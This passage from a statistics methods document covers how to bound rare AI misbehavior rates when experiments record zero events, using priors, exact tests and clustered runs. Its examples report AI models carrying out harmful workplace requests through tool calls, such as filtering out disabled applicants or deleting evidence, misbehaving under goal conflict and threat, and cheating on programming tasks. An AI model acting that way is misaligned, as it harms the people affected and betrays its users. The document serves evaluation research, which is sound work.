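Even when a posterior mean exists, it can be implausibly large. Ghosh and colleagues analyzed heart scans from 80 patients, in which two features separated the data. After centering, the posterior mean of one feature's coefficient was 10.0 with Cauchy priors, 2.7 with normal priors and 3.2 with t priors with seven degrees of freedom, which have heavier tails than normal priors but lighter tails than Cauchy priors. On 187 other patients, the normal priors gave slightly fewer wrong predictions than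 the Cauchy priors (25.1% versus 27.3%). Ghosh and colleagues recommend normal priors for separated data, or the t prior if robustness is a concern. They still consider Cauchy priors a good default for data without separation, and a reasonable choice if the researcher only wants the most probable coefficient values.

Gelman and colleagues found that Cauchy priors predicted better than normal ones on average across 45 public data sets. But the outcome's frequency in those data sets ranged from 13% to 79%, so the comparison provides little evidence about rates near zero. Ghosh and colleagues' recommendation seems more relevant to an experiment with an empty cell.

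### Baselines near zero

A default prior that centers the baseline log-odds on zero centers the baseline rate on 50%. In misbehavior experiments the baseline may be 0.1%, which is a log-odds of −6.9. The table shows the results of four priors on the log-odds for a single cell with 50 runs and no misbehavior. "Normal(−5, 2)" means a normal distribution with mean −5 and standard deviation 2. For comparison, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 5.8%.

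| Prior for the baseline log-odds | Central 95% of prior rates | Prior probability of 0/50 | Posterior mean rate after 0/50 | 95% upper limit after 0/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal(0, 1) | 12% to 88% | 0.05% | 5.8% | 11% |
| Normal(0, 2.5) | 0.7% to 99.3% | 5% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Normal(−5, 2) | 0.01% to 25% | 60% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Cauchy(0, 10) | practically 0% to 100% | 37% | 0.14% | 0.8% |

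The Normal(0, 1) prior pulls estimates strongly away from low rates. After 50 clean runs, the posterior mean equals the exact upper bound. After 1,000 clean runs, it is still 0.53%, above the exact upper bound of 0.30%.

The Cauchy prior with scale 10 fails in the opposite direction. It puts 31% of its probability on rates below 0.1% and another 31% on rates above 99.9%, although it looks like the vaguest of the four. Fifty runs with no events rule out the high rates and leave the very low ones, so the upper limit drops to 0.8%. If the true rate were 1%, 61% of 50-run experiments would have no events, and their upper limits would wrongly exclude the true rate.

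### Checking a prior before the experiment

Few people have intuitions about log-odds, so a researcher should translate a prior into rates and counts before using it. The usual method, a prior predictive check, has three steps:

1. Draw a value for every coefficient from its prior.
2. Convert the values into a misbehavior rate for each cell, and simulate the planned number of runs at those rates.
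3. Repeat this thousands of times and see whether the simulated experiments look like ones that could really happen.

The third column of the table is one such check. Under the Normal(0, 1) prior, only about one in 1,800 cells of 50 runs would have no misbehavior. Yet 74 of the 253 model-scenario pairings of Järviniemi and colleagues had none, though the number of runs varied. A researcher who knew this would reject the prior without seeing any new data.

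*Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (Rainey, 2016) proposes a shorter way to check the prior for a separated coefficient, called the partial prior distribution. The researcher first fits the model by maximum likelihood to get reasonable values for the other coefficients, then holds those values fixed and converts the prior for the separated coefficient directly into rates.

In the two-cell example, the goal-conflict rate is fixed at 10%, so a positive coefficient means a baseline rate below 10%. A normal prior with scale 2.5, restricted to positive values, gives a 50% chance that the baseline rate is above 2.0% and a 5% chance that it is below 0.08%. With a scale of 5, those two rates fall to 0.4% and about one in 160,000. The wider prior therefore better suits someone who thinks the model might misbehave once in 100,000 baseline runs.

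The initial fit uses the data, but only to find the part of the prior that matters. Rainey opposes choosing a prior by whether its *posterior* looks reasonable, since this would bias the result. The prior's scale matters mainly for the separated coefficient. In his simulations, estimates of another coefficient, whose true value was 0.5, averaged close to 0.5 in most settings and about 0.4 in the worst.

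### A sensitivity table for 0 out of 50

For a single rate, beta priors make it easy to see how much the answer depends on the prior. The table compares six of them after 50 and after 500 clean runs.

| Prior | Prior mean | Posterior mean, 0/50 | 95% upper limit, 0/50 | 95% upper limit, 0/500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 2.9% | 6.7% | 0.91% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.9% | 5.7% | 0.60% |
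| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.59% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 0.38% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.67% | 2.0% | 0.50% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.29% | 0.20% |

After 50 runs, the highest upper limit is 23 times the lowest. After 500 runs, it is less than five times the lowest.

The Beta(1, 99) prior, which favors low rates, has the same effect as starting from a uniform prior and adding 98 clean runs. Beta(1, 999) adds 998 clean runs, about twenty times as many as there are runs in a 50-run experiment. If 3 of those 50 runs showed misbehavior, the observed rate would be 6%, but the posterior mean under Beta(1, 999) would be only 0.38%.

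Such a prior is justified if the additional runs are real and relevant. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method for scoring language models, lets researchers use earlier results as a prior when they can justify it. For a safety claim, this would mean treating a previous model's runs without misbehavior as if the new model had produced them. If training has changed the behavior, that assumption could hide the change.

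### A wider prior is not neutral about an interaction

Researchers who distrust priors often make them very wide. When the baseline is empty, a very wide prior on the interaction can produce false confidence that the interaction is negative. In the running example, if the other three cells stay at their observed rates, the interaction equals 4.23 plus the baseline's log-odds. The data rule out large positive values, which would require a high baseline rate, but allow any negative value.

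A normal prior centered on zero gives a 50% probability to a negative interaction. After 50 clean baseline runs, that probability rises to 74% if the prior's standard deviation is 1, 88% if it is 2.5 and 97% if it is 10. Widening the prior moves probability to extreme values on both sides, but the data eliminate only the extreme positive ones. Reporting the 97% would suggest strong evidence for a negative interaction, although the likelihood-ratio test for the same interaction had a p-value of 0.27.

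### Partial pooling

Misbehavior experiments often cover many scenarios or AI models, and the results from some can supply a prior for the others. In a hierarchical, or multilevel, model, the log-odds $\theta_j$ of scenario $j$ come from a common distribution:

$$\theta_j \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \sigma).$$

The analysis estimates the average $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ together with all the scenario rates. Each scenario's estimate moves toward the average, and moves further if the scenario has few runs or the scenarios are similar. This is partial pooling, a compromise between analyzing every scenario separately and combining all the runs into one rate.

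The data in an empty cell don't give a finite estimate of its log-odds, so the estimate depends heavily on the spread $\sigma$. Suppose that the average scenario has a rate of 10% and one scenario has 0 misbehaviors in 50 runs. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the most probable log-odds for that scenario correspond to a rate of 9.6%. If $\sigma$ is 1, the rate is 2.7%, and if $\sigma$ is 3, it is 0.6%.

Pooling is reasonable if there was no prior reason to expect the scenario with zero events to differ from the others. It is misleading if misbehavior was impossible there, for instance because the model couldn't operate the tools, since the estimate would then include risk from other scenarios. Pooling AI models can also mislead if some never cheat and others always do, as in Ozer and Nti's programming tasks, because a bell curve fits their log-odds poorly.

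### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, offers hierarchical Bayesian regression as an alternative to t-tests and simple averages, especially for expensive agent evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. Its examples concern capabilities rather than misbehavior.

In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly. The prior for the overall log-odds was Normal(0, 1), with a further spread around it, and the prior for the spread between subject areas was a half-normal distribution (the positive half of a bell curve) with scale 0.1. The two subject areas differ by 1.8 in log-odds, much more than expected under this prior. The data outweighed the prior because each area had more than 1,000 answers.

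With 50 runs and a rate near zero, the same settings would be a poor choice. A rate of 0.1% lies about six standard deviations from the center of the prior when all its levels are combined. HiBayES's *Statistical Models* documentation page also uses a center of 0 and a scale of 1 in its examples, but users can change both. A researcher studying rare misbehavior could start with a center of −5 and a scale of 2. The software also offers exponential priors for the spread when the half-normal ones are too informative.

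Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower credible interval lies entirely within the wider one. This rule needs care with empty cells. Suppose one model has 0 misbehaviors in 50 runs and another has 0 in 500. With uniform priors, the narrowest 95% intervals are 0% to 5.7% and 0% to 0.6%. The second lies inside the first, so the models would count as equivalent, even though the first model's rate could be many times higher.

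Their third example is closer to a misbehavior experiment. Four models attempted 165 agent tasks from the GAIA benchmark, generally ten times per task, and usually passed either all attempts at a task or none. An ordinary regression fits such data badly because it predicts more tasks with intermediate results. Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $p\varphi$ and $(1-p)\varphi$. When $\varphi$ is small, most rates are near 0% or 100%. The beta-binomial model predicted the data better than the ordinary regression, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for agent evaluations. It suits experiments in which some scenarios never produce misbehavior and others nearly always do.

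The AI Security Institute has since extended its statistical work to scoring. Its paper *LLM judges on trial* introduces a framework that estimates how reliable an AI judge is while also answering the main research question. The judge's reliability matters when a cell has no events, because one wrongly flagged transcript can reverse the sign of an interaction.

### Does the answer come from the prior?

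The main objection to these methods is that the researcher chooses the prior, which then determines the answer. This is true of the upper limit of a separated coefficient, because the data do not set one.

Luettgau and colleagues reply that a Bayesian analysis at least states its assumptions, so others can criticize them. The alternatives also make assumptions. Firth's penalty, for example, is itself a prior. Rainey shows that it often gives smaller estimates and narrower intervals than even highly skeptical priors, so a researcher who uses it to avoid choosing a prior may be using an unusually strong one.

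A weakly informative prior can contain little information compared with the whole dataset and still strongly affect a separated coefficient. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior--likelihood discordance* (2014) measured how much information priors added to a regression that predicted lupus in 55 people. The Cauchy prior with scale 2.5 was worth about two to six data points, no more than 10% of the information in the data. That is reassuring for ordinary coefficients, but in the direction of separation the data provide almost no information, so even a prior worth half an event determines the limit.

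The objection is much weaker against the lower limit. In the two-cell example, every prior in the first table gave a lower limit above zero, so the conclusion that goal conflict increases misbehavior did not depend on which one was used. A researcher can show whether a conclusion depends on the prior by choosing two or three priors before the experiment, including one that a skeptic would accept, and reporting the results for all of them. If the results have similar lower limits but different upper limits, it is sensible to report that the odds ratio is at least a certain size and that the experiment can't determine how much larger it might be.

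## Exact methods

Exact methods calculate the probability of each result an experiment could have produced and compare the observed result with that distribution. Unlike Firth's method and Bayesian priors, which keep estimates finite by adding information to the data, exact methods add no information. The Clopper-Pearson interval applies this approach to a single rate. Comparing two cells is harder because the probabilities also depend on the unknown baseline rate, and the methods below differ mainly in how they handle that rate.

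### Fisher's exact test

For the two cells with 0 and 5 misbehaviors in 50 runs each, Fisher's test treats the total of five as fixed and is based on the ways those misbehaviors could have been divided between the cells. If goal conflict has no effect, the misbehaviors were equally likely to occur in any of the 75,287,520 possible sets of five runs from the 100.

| Misbehaviors without / with goal conflict | Ways | Probability |
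|---|---|---|
| 0 / 5 | 2,118,760 | 2.8% |
| 1 / 4 | 11,515,000 | 15.3% |
| 2 / 3 | 24,010,000 | 31.9% |
| 3 / 2 | 24,010,000 | 31.9% |
| 4 / 1 | 11,515,000 | 15.3% |
| 5 / 0 | 2,118,760 | 2.8% |

The calculation no longer involves the baseline rate, because that rate affects how many misbehaviors occur but not how they divide between two cells with equal rates. The two-sided p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all results no more probable than the observed one. Here those results are 0 / 5 and 5 / 0, so $p = 0.056$.

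When the groups differ in size, the two-sided version of Fisher's exact test can be defined in more than one way. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, point out that R and SAS by default use one definition for the p-value and another for the confidence interval. For 7 events in 262 against 30 in 494, the p-value is just below 0.05, but a confidence interval of the kind these programs print can still include an odds ratio of 1.

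### Too few possible p-values

If two conditions have 50 runs each and five misbehaviors in total, the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test can only be 0.056, 0.36 or 1, so no split of the five is significant at the 5% level. If the baseline has no misbehaviors, the other condition must have at least six for the difference to be significant, and six gives $p = 0.027$.

This makes the test conservative, meaning its real false-positive rate is below the stated one. If the true rate is 4% in both cells, 79% of experiments have five or fewer misbehaviors in total, and none of those can reach significance. The overall false-positive rate is then 0.4% instead of 5%. A test this conservative also misses many real effects.

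One remedy is to decide borderline cases at random, so that the false-positive rate is exactly 5%. Hardly anyone uses it, because two researchers who apply such a test to the same data can reach opposite conclusions. In an example from Fay and Hunsberger with 15 observations, the chance of this is 42%.

The mid-p value, which Lancaster proposed in 1961, is more practical. It counts only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of anything more extreme. For 0 against 5, the one-sided p-value of 0.028 becomes 0.014, and doubling it gives 0.028. (The formula in Stata's *exlogistic* manual subtracts half the probability of the observed table but keeps all of its mirror image, which gives 0.042.)

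With the mid-p value, the false-positive rate is no longer guaranteed to stay below 5%. With 50 runs per cell, it is about 1.5% if both true rates are 4%, but about 5.7% if both are 50%. Fay and Hunsberger cite a calculation over 3,125 combinations of sample size and rate, in which the mid-p test stayed within 5% in 90–95% of cases. *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011) quotes Agresti and Gottard's argument that an error rate close to the stated one is more sensible than one that is always below it. When both rates are near zero, the mid-p test is usually still conservative, so losing the guarantee seems to matter little there.

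### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

An unconditional test keeps the guarantee without fixing the total. It has three steps:

1. Rank all possible pairs of counts by how strongly they suggest a difference. With 50 runs per cell, there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 pairs.
2. Assume that both cells have the same true rate, and calculate the probability of a pair ranked at least as high as the observed one.
3. Repeat this for every rate from 0% to 100%, and take the highest probability as the p-value.

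George Barnard introduced this approach in 1945. "Barnard's test" can refer to tests that rank the pairs in different ways, including his own ranking, which he built up pair by pair, and a common one that uses the score statistic from the chi-squared test. Boschloo's test, from 1970, ranks the pairs by their Fisher p-values and never gives a larger p-value than Fisher's test.

| Test | Two-sided p-value for 0/50 against 5/50 |
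|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.056 |
| Boschloo | 0.035 |
| Mid-p (doubled one-sided value) | 0.028 |
| Barnard, ranked by the score statistic | 0.024 |

All four values are larger than the 0.007 from the likelihood-ratio test, which supports the earlier suspicion that this test overstates the evidence here.

The third step can make the p-value larger than necessary. If the common rate is 5%, as observed, the probability behind Boschloo's p-value is 1.8%. It rises to 3.5% at rates such as 50%, which are implausible for these data. To avoid this, Berger and Boos proposed searching only the rates inside a very wide confidence interval, such as 99.9%, and adding the interval's error probability (0.001) to the p-value, which preserves the guarantee.

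In *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025) calculated how much these choices affect power. One of their cases closely resembles a misbehavior experiment, with 50 observations per group and true rates of 1% and 15%. At a one-sided level of 2.5%, Fisher's test detects the difference 64% of the time. A Berger-Boos test detects it 76% of the time when ranked by mid-p values and 81% when ranked by the score statistic. If the low-rate group has only 20 observations and the other has 80, with true rates of 1% and 21%, Fisher's test has 53% power, compared with 76% for both Berger-Boos tests.

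Baas and colleagues also built their own test. A computer chooses which results count as significant so that average power is as high as possible while the false-positive rate stays within its limit at every true rate. In the two cases above, the test's power is 81% and 80%. The calculation takes up to about two hours for 300 observations, but each design needs it only once. Averaged over all rates, the test's power was at most about two percentage points higher than that of the Berger-Boos tests, so for most experiments, replacing Fisher's test matters much more than which of these tests replaces it.

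Fay and Hunsberger advise against maximizing power, because it can lead to inconsistent results at different significance levels. Baas and colleagues avoid this inconsistency in their p-values by requiring any result that is significant at a strict level to remain significant at looser ones.

Unconditional tests have oddities too. In an example from Fay and Hunsberger, comparing 5 successes in 9 with 7 in 7 gives a p-value of 0.0496. Adding one observation to the second group would raise the p-value above 0.05, whether that observation was a success or a failure.

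### Should the total be fixed?

The main argument for Fisher's test is that the total number of events contains little information about whether two rates differ. Five misbehaviors in 100 runs could come from two rates of 5% or from rates of 0% and 10%. The statistician Frank Yates made this argument in 1984, and most discussants of his paper, including Barnard, agreed. Yates also blamed the dispute on excessive attachment to the 5% significance level. A researcher who reports $p = 0.056$ and lets readers judge it loses much less information than one who declares "no effect."

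The argument against treating the total number of misbehaving runs as fixed is that researchers set only the number of runs per cell, say 50, and the model's behavior determines how many go wrong. Treating the total as fixed also leaves fewer possible results to compare, which worsens the discreteness. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* notes that discreteness affects conditional tests much more than unconditional ones. This matters most when rates are near zero, because the total may be only three or four and Fisher's test may be unable to reach significance.

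Fay and Hunsberger recommend an unconditional test ranked by mid-p values when power matters, Fisher's test when speed matters, and the mid-p test when a guarantee isn't essential. Speed is rarely a problem when comparing two cells of a misbehavior experiment, so an unconditional test planned in advance is usually the better choice. Every guarantee in this section assumes independent runs.

### Exact logistic regression

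Exact conditional logistic regression extends Fisher's idea to several factors. According to SAS's *Exact Conditional Logistic Regression*, David Cox set out the theory in 1970. It was of little practical use until 1987, when Hirji, Mehta and Patel published an efficient way to do the counting it requires. In *Exact logistic regression*, Mehta and Patel (1995) presented the method to medical statisticians as an alternative to maximum likelihood.

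Each coefficient has a sufficient statistic, a total that contains all the information in the data about that coefficient. For the intercept, it is the number of misbehaviors. For a factor coded 0 or 1, it is the number of misbehaviors in runs where the factor is on. To study one coefficient, the method fixes the sufficient statistics of all the others at their observed values. The other coefficients then contribute the same amount to every remaining arrangement of the data and cancel out. If $T$ is the remaining statistic, $\beta$ is its coefficient and $c(t)$ is the number of arrangements with $T = t$, then

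$$\Pr(T = t) = \frac{c(t)\,e^{\beta t}}{\sum_u c(u)\,e^{\beta u}}.$$

In the running example, the statistic for the interaction is the number of misbehaviors in the cell with both factors, which was 20. The method fixes the totals at 29 misbehaviors overall, 25 with goal conflict and 24 with the threat. If the combined cell has $t$ misbehaviors, the goal-conflict-only cell must have $25-t$, the threat-only cell $24-t$, and the baseline $29-25-24+t = t-20$. No count can be negative, so $t$ must be between 20 and 24.

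| Neither | Goal conflict only | Threat only | Both | Probability with no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 56.2% |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 21 | 37.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 23 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 0.003% |

The observed $t$ is the lowest possible value and also the most probable one if there is no interaction, so the two-sided p-value is 1. As with the likelihood-ratio test, no baseline count could have provided significant evidence of a negative interaction.

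The upper confidence limit is the coefficient at which a count as low as 20 has a probability of only 2.5%. Dividing every $c(t)$ by $c(20)$ and writing $x = e^\beta$, the equation is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.6608x + 0.1135x^2 + 0.00564x^3 + 0.00006x^4} = 0.025.$$

The solution is $x = 12.6$, or $\beta = 2.53$. There is no lower limit, since a more negative interaction only makes the observed result more probable. The 95% interval therefore runs from minus infinity to 2.53, while the profile interval has an upper limit of 1.48. The guarantee usually makes the interval wide, and the small number of possible values of $t$ makes it wider still.

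The same method can estimate the effect of goal conflict without the threat. When the regression includes the interaction, the fixed totals mean that the baseline and goal-conflict cells have five misbehaviors between them, and the calculation is the same as Fisher's exact test. It puts the odds ratio at 0.95 or higher, with no upper limit.

Programs may report that result differently. Under Stata's rules, $p = 0.056$ and the lower confidence limit for the odds ratio is 0.95. When the estimate is infinite, the SAS documentation describes a one-sided p-value and a single finite limit with the whole 5% in one tail. Under those rules, $p = 0.028$ and the lower limit is 1.28, so the same data appear significant. But a worked example from SAS describes 2.5% in each tail. Researchers should state which convention they used and preferably choose it before the experiment.

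### Median-unbiased estimates

Conditional maximum likelihood can still give infinite estimates. In the running example, its estimate of the interaction is minus infinity, as in ordinary regression. *Bias-reduced and separation-proof conditional logistic regression with small or sparse data sets* reports the same problem in an animal experiment and a lung cancer study.

Stata and SAS then print a median-unbiased estimate, using a method that Hirji, Tsiatis and Mehta published in 1989. When the observed statistic is at the edge of its range, the estimate is the coefficient that gives the observed value a probability of 50%. With no interaction, the observed value of 20 has a probability of 56%. A slightly positive interaction lowers this to 50%, so the estimate is +0.21. Firth's estimate for the same data is −0.56.

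The two estimates differ in sign because they follow different rules for choosing a number, and the interval includes every negative value and many positive ones. If the baseline had one misbehavior, the conditional maximum likelihood estimate would be finite, at +0.36, with an exact interval from −3.8 to 3.1. The printed estimate would therefore change only from +0.21 to +0.36, while Firth's would jump from −0.56 to +0.55. The smaller change doesn't make the direction of the interaction any clearer, because the exact interval includes both negative and positive values whether the baseline has zero misbehaviors or one.

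A median-unbiased estimate can also be far from the truth. SAS's *Firth’s Penalized Likelihood Compared with Other Approaches* simulates 1,000 tables in which one cell is almost certain to be empty and the true odds ratio is $e^{16}$, or about 8.9 million. The median-unbiased estimates average 152, and Firth's average 232. The largest upper limit from Firth's method is 111,317, far below the true value. The exact intervals have no upper limit, so they can't fall entirely below the true value.

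Bacchetti, in *Infinite Estimates*, finds it odd to single out the median-unbiased value, because larger values fit the data at least as well. He suggests that researchers can report the infinite estimate alongside the exact interval. That seems the clearest choice for an interaction with an empty cell, where a finite estimate could attract undue attention.

### When only one arrangement is possible

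Fixing the other totals sometimes leaves only one possible value of the statistic. That value then has a probability of 100% whatever the coefficient is, so the method can't provide an estimate, an interval or a useful test. Statisticians call such a conditional distribution degenerate.

This happens in the earlier example where goal conflict seemed necessary for misbehavior, with counts of 0, 5, 0 and 20. The totals are 25 misbehaviors overall, 25 with goal conflict and 20 with the threat. Every misbehavior must therefore occur with goal conflict, so all 20 with the threat must be in the combined cell. Ordinary regression could not determine this interaction either, but the exact method at least makes the lack of information obvious.

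Fitting a separate baseline for each of many scenarios can leave an exact method with nothing to analyze. As in ordinary regression, a scenario in which misbehavior never or always occurred drops out of the comparison, and this can happen to every scenario.

Continuous predictors cause problems even when no cell is empty. Suppose a researcher adjusts for the length of each transcript, and the model misbehaved in three runs of 812, 1,047 and 1,391 tokens. The method then compares these runs only with other sets of three whose lengths also add up to 3,250. There may be no other such set, and then the effect of goal conflict can't be estimated. Grouping the transcripts into short, medium and long usually solves this but makes the adjustment for length less precise.

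A nearly degenerate distribution is slow to sample from. UCLA's *exact logistic regression* tutorial analyzes the admission of 30 applicants with an R package that draws random arrangements instead of listing them all. The program needed five million draws because so few were usable for one of the coefficients.

### The cost of counting

There are about $7 \times 10^{34}$ ways to place 29 misbehaviors among the 200 runs of the running example, too many for any computer to list. But runs in the same cell are interchangeable, which reduces the problem to the five rows of the table above. The method is therefore quick for a small crossed design and becomes slow when many runs have their own combination of predictors.

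The 1987 algorithm goes through the data one observation at a time and keeps a count for each combination of totals reached so far. It discards any combination that can no longer reach the observed totals. In an example from Stata's manual, 14 of 47 infants had HIV, so there are over 341 billion ways to arrange the outcomes but only 326 combinations of totals. Later algorithms prune the search further or sample from it. SAS suggests Firth's method as a much faster alternative but warns that it might not converge.

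Exact methods are most worth the effort when a regression needs many baselines with only a few runs each. In another SAS simulation, each data set had 20 matched pairs and a separate intercept for every pair. The conditional and exact methods both gave an average odds ratio of 4.2, and Firth's method gave 4.9. Ordinary logistic regression gave 112, because its estimates were roughly the squares of the conditional ones. An experiment that runs each of many scenarios once with a threat and once without it has the same structure. If the scenarios need separate baselines, conditional regression is a better starting point than ordinary regression, and the exact version is useful when the two outcomes differ in only a few pairs.

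## Repeated runs that are not independent

The exact bound, Fisher's test, Firth's method and the other methods for counts assume that runs are independent. But misbehavior experiments often repeat a scenario many times, translate or reword it, or let several agents share a chat. Five hundred runs of ten scenarios may then provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent runs. Researchers can usually estimate that number from the data, but not if the runs contain no events.

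Whether runs count as independent depends partly on the question. Fifty separate runs of one prompt are independent evidence about that prompt, but not about scenarios of that kind, because all 50 share whatever makes that prompt tempting or harmless. Agents that read each other's messages, like the teammates in Ozer and colleagues' experiment, are dependent for either question.

### The effective number of runs

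Statisticians call a group of related runs, such as runs of the same scenario, a cluster. They use the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, to measure the dependence within clusters. $\rho$ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 if every scenario has the same misbehavior rate and 1 if the model always misbehaves in some scenarios and never in the others.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimated rate. With $m$ runs per cluster, it is

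$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

a formula that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1965 work on survey sampling by Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of runs. For ten scenarios with 50 runs each and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.1 = 5.9$, so the 500 runs are worth about 85 independent ones.

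Repeating the same scenarios soon stops helping, because the effective number of runs per scenario cannot exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times. The ratings of an item had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran 225 short stories 30 times each at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers nearly identical across runs. Treating the 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

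No standard value of $\rho$ suits every experiment. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each underlying rule and found an average correlation of 0.90. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a median of only 0.001 for the difference between two models' scores on the same question. Even a correlation of 0.001 would double the variance in clusters of 1,000 runs.

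### Why zeros do not reveal the correlation

To estimate $\rho$, a researcher compares the variation between scenarios with the variation within them. If all 500 runs score 0, both are zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Maximum likelihood can't identify $\rho$ either, because if the true rate is zero, every run scores 0 whatever $\rho$ is. If the true rate is above zero, a higher rate with strongly correlated runs can make 500 zeros about as likely as a lower rate with independent runs.

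The beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own rate, shows how much this matters. If the average rate is $p$, the probability of no events in $m$ runs of one scenario is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1} \frac{(1-\rho)(1-p) + j\rho}{(1-\rho) + j\rho}.$$

Each factor is the probability that the next run is clean after $j$ clean ones. With $p = 1\%$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the first run has a 1% chance of misbehavior. After 49 clean runs, the fiftieth has only a 0.16% chance, because the scenario is probably harmless. The probability of no events in all ten scenarios is 18%, compared with 0.7% for 500 independent runs.

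The table gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the average rate after 500 clean runs in ten scenarios.

| Assumed $\rho$ | Effective runs | Bound from effective runs | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 336 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 85 | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 26% |

The two bounds differ because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, and that variance doesn't determine the probability of a zero count. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) therefore advises against putting the effective number of runs into the exact formula and recommends a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations (explained below).

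The beta-binomial bound can be too low, however. Suppose the model misbehaves in 13% of runs in about a quarter of scenarios and never in the rest. The correlation is again 0.1, but the average rate is 3.4%, twice the beta-binomial bound, and ten clean scenarios would still occur 5% of the time. The bound depends on how the rates vary between scenarios as well as on $\rho$, and data with no events cannot determine either.

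Kaur's reporting template asks evaluators to estimate $\rho$ from the run or to state an upper limit for it. With no events, they can only state an upper limit. A researcher can base it on cells with events, for example by checking whether the misbehaviors under goal conflict came from one scenario or from many. This assumes that runs are equally correlated where misbehavior is rare, so it makes sense to also report the bound on the misbehavior rate for a higher $\rho$.

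### Lumen-bench's three zero counts

Lumen-bench, the October 2026 benchmark with paired harmless tasks mentioned earlier, shows how large the difference can be. Bonás and colleagues wrote 108 requests in Portuguese, each asking an assistant to do something clearly wrong at work, such as filtering out job applicants with a disability or deleting evidence before a lawsuit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi.

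Each request came in six versions. One had no added pressure, and each of the other five added a sentence that invoked a superior, a deadline, what colleagues do, prior approval or earlier cooperation. The system prompt either told the model to refuse unethical requests or left that instruction out. The 108 scenarios, five languages, six versions and two system prompts made 6,480 combinations. Each of 30 models ran every combination once, for 194,400 runs in total.

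The models had 21 ordinary office tools, such as one for sending messages and one for processing job candidates. A run counted as harmful only if the model called a tool with meaningful inputs and if a judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, decided that the call carried out the harmful request. Overall, 2.76% of runs were harmful with the ethical system prompt and 13.64% with the neutral one. Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 46%, the rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

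Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each had 0 harmful runs in 6,480. None of them called any tool in response to a harmful request, so the judge had no calls to misclassify. The zeros are not equally strong evidence, because the models differed in how many of the 110 paired harmless tasks they completed. Gemini completed all of them, GPT-5.4 completed 87 and Claude Haiku only 61, so some of Claude Haiku's runs may have been clean because it struggled with the tools or was too cautious.

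Two upper bounds are possible for each of these models:

| Unit | Count | 95% upper bound | What the bound limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 / 6,480 | 0.05% | The average rate per run over these same 6,480 combinations |
| Scenario | 0 / 108 | 2.7% | The share of similar scenarios in which at least one of the 60 combinations would produce harm |

The first bound is valid even if some combinations are riskier than others, as long as the model's random choices in one run don't affect another run. It describes what would happen if the benchmark were repeated. Applying it to new scenarios requires assuming that the 60 runs of a scenario are as informative as 60 runs of different scenarios.

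The second bound allows for any correlation between runs of the same scenario. It is also an upper bound on the average rate per run in new scenarios, because that rate can't be higher than the share of scenarios with at least one harmful run. But it treats the 108 scenarios as a random sample from a larger population, although the researchers wrote them to fit eleven ethical categories. A different set of categories could give different results.

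The average rate in new scenarios of the same kind could be well below 2.7%, because translations and added pressure change what models do. With the ethical system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B took harmful actions in 1.2% of English runs and 40.2% of Hindi runs, so a Hindi run doesn't simply repeat the English one. For 108 scenarios with no harmful runs, the beta-binomial bound is 0.15% with $\rho = 0.1$ and 0.6% with $\rho = 0.5$. Bonás and colleagues released the data, and 27 of the models had harmful runs, so a researcher could estimate $\rho$ for those models to see which bound is more realistic.

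Some published results don't identify the unit. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience, is unknown.

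### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap is a common way to account for dependence between runs. It resamples whole scenarios, teams or models instead of single runs, so the spread of the resampled estimates reflects the correlation between runs in the same cluster.

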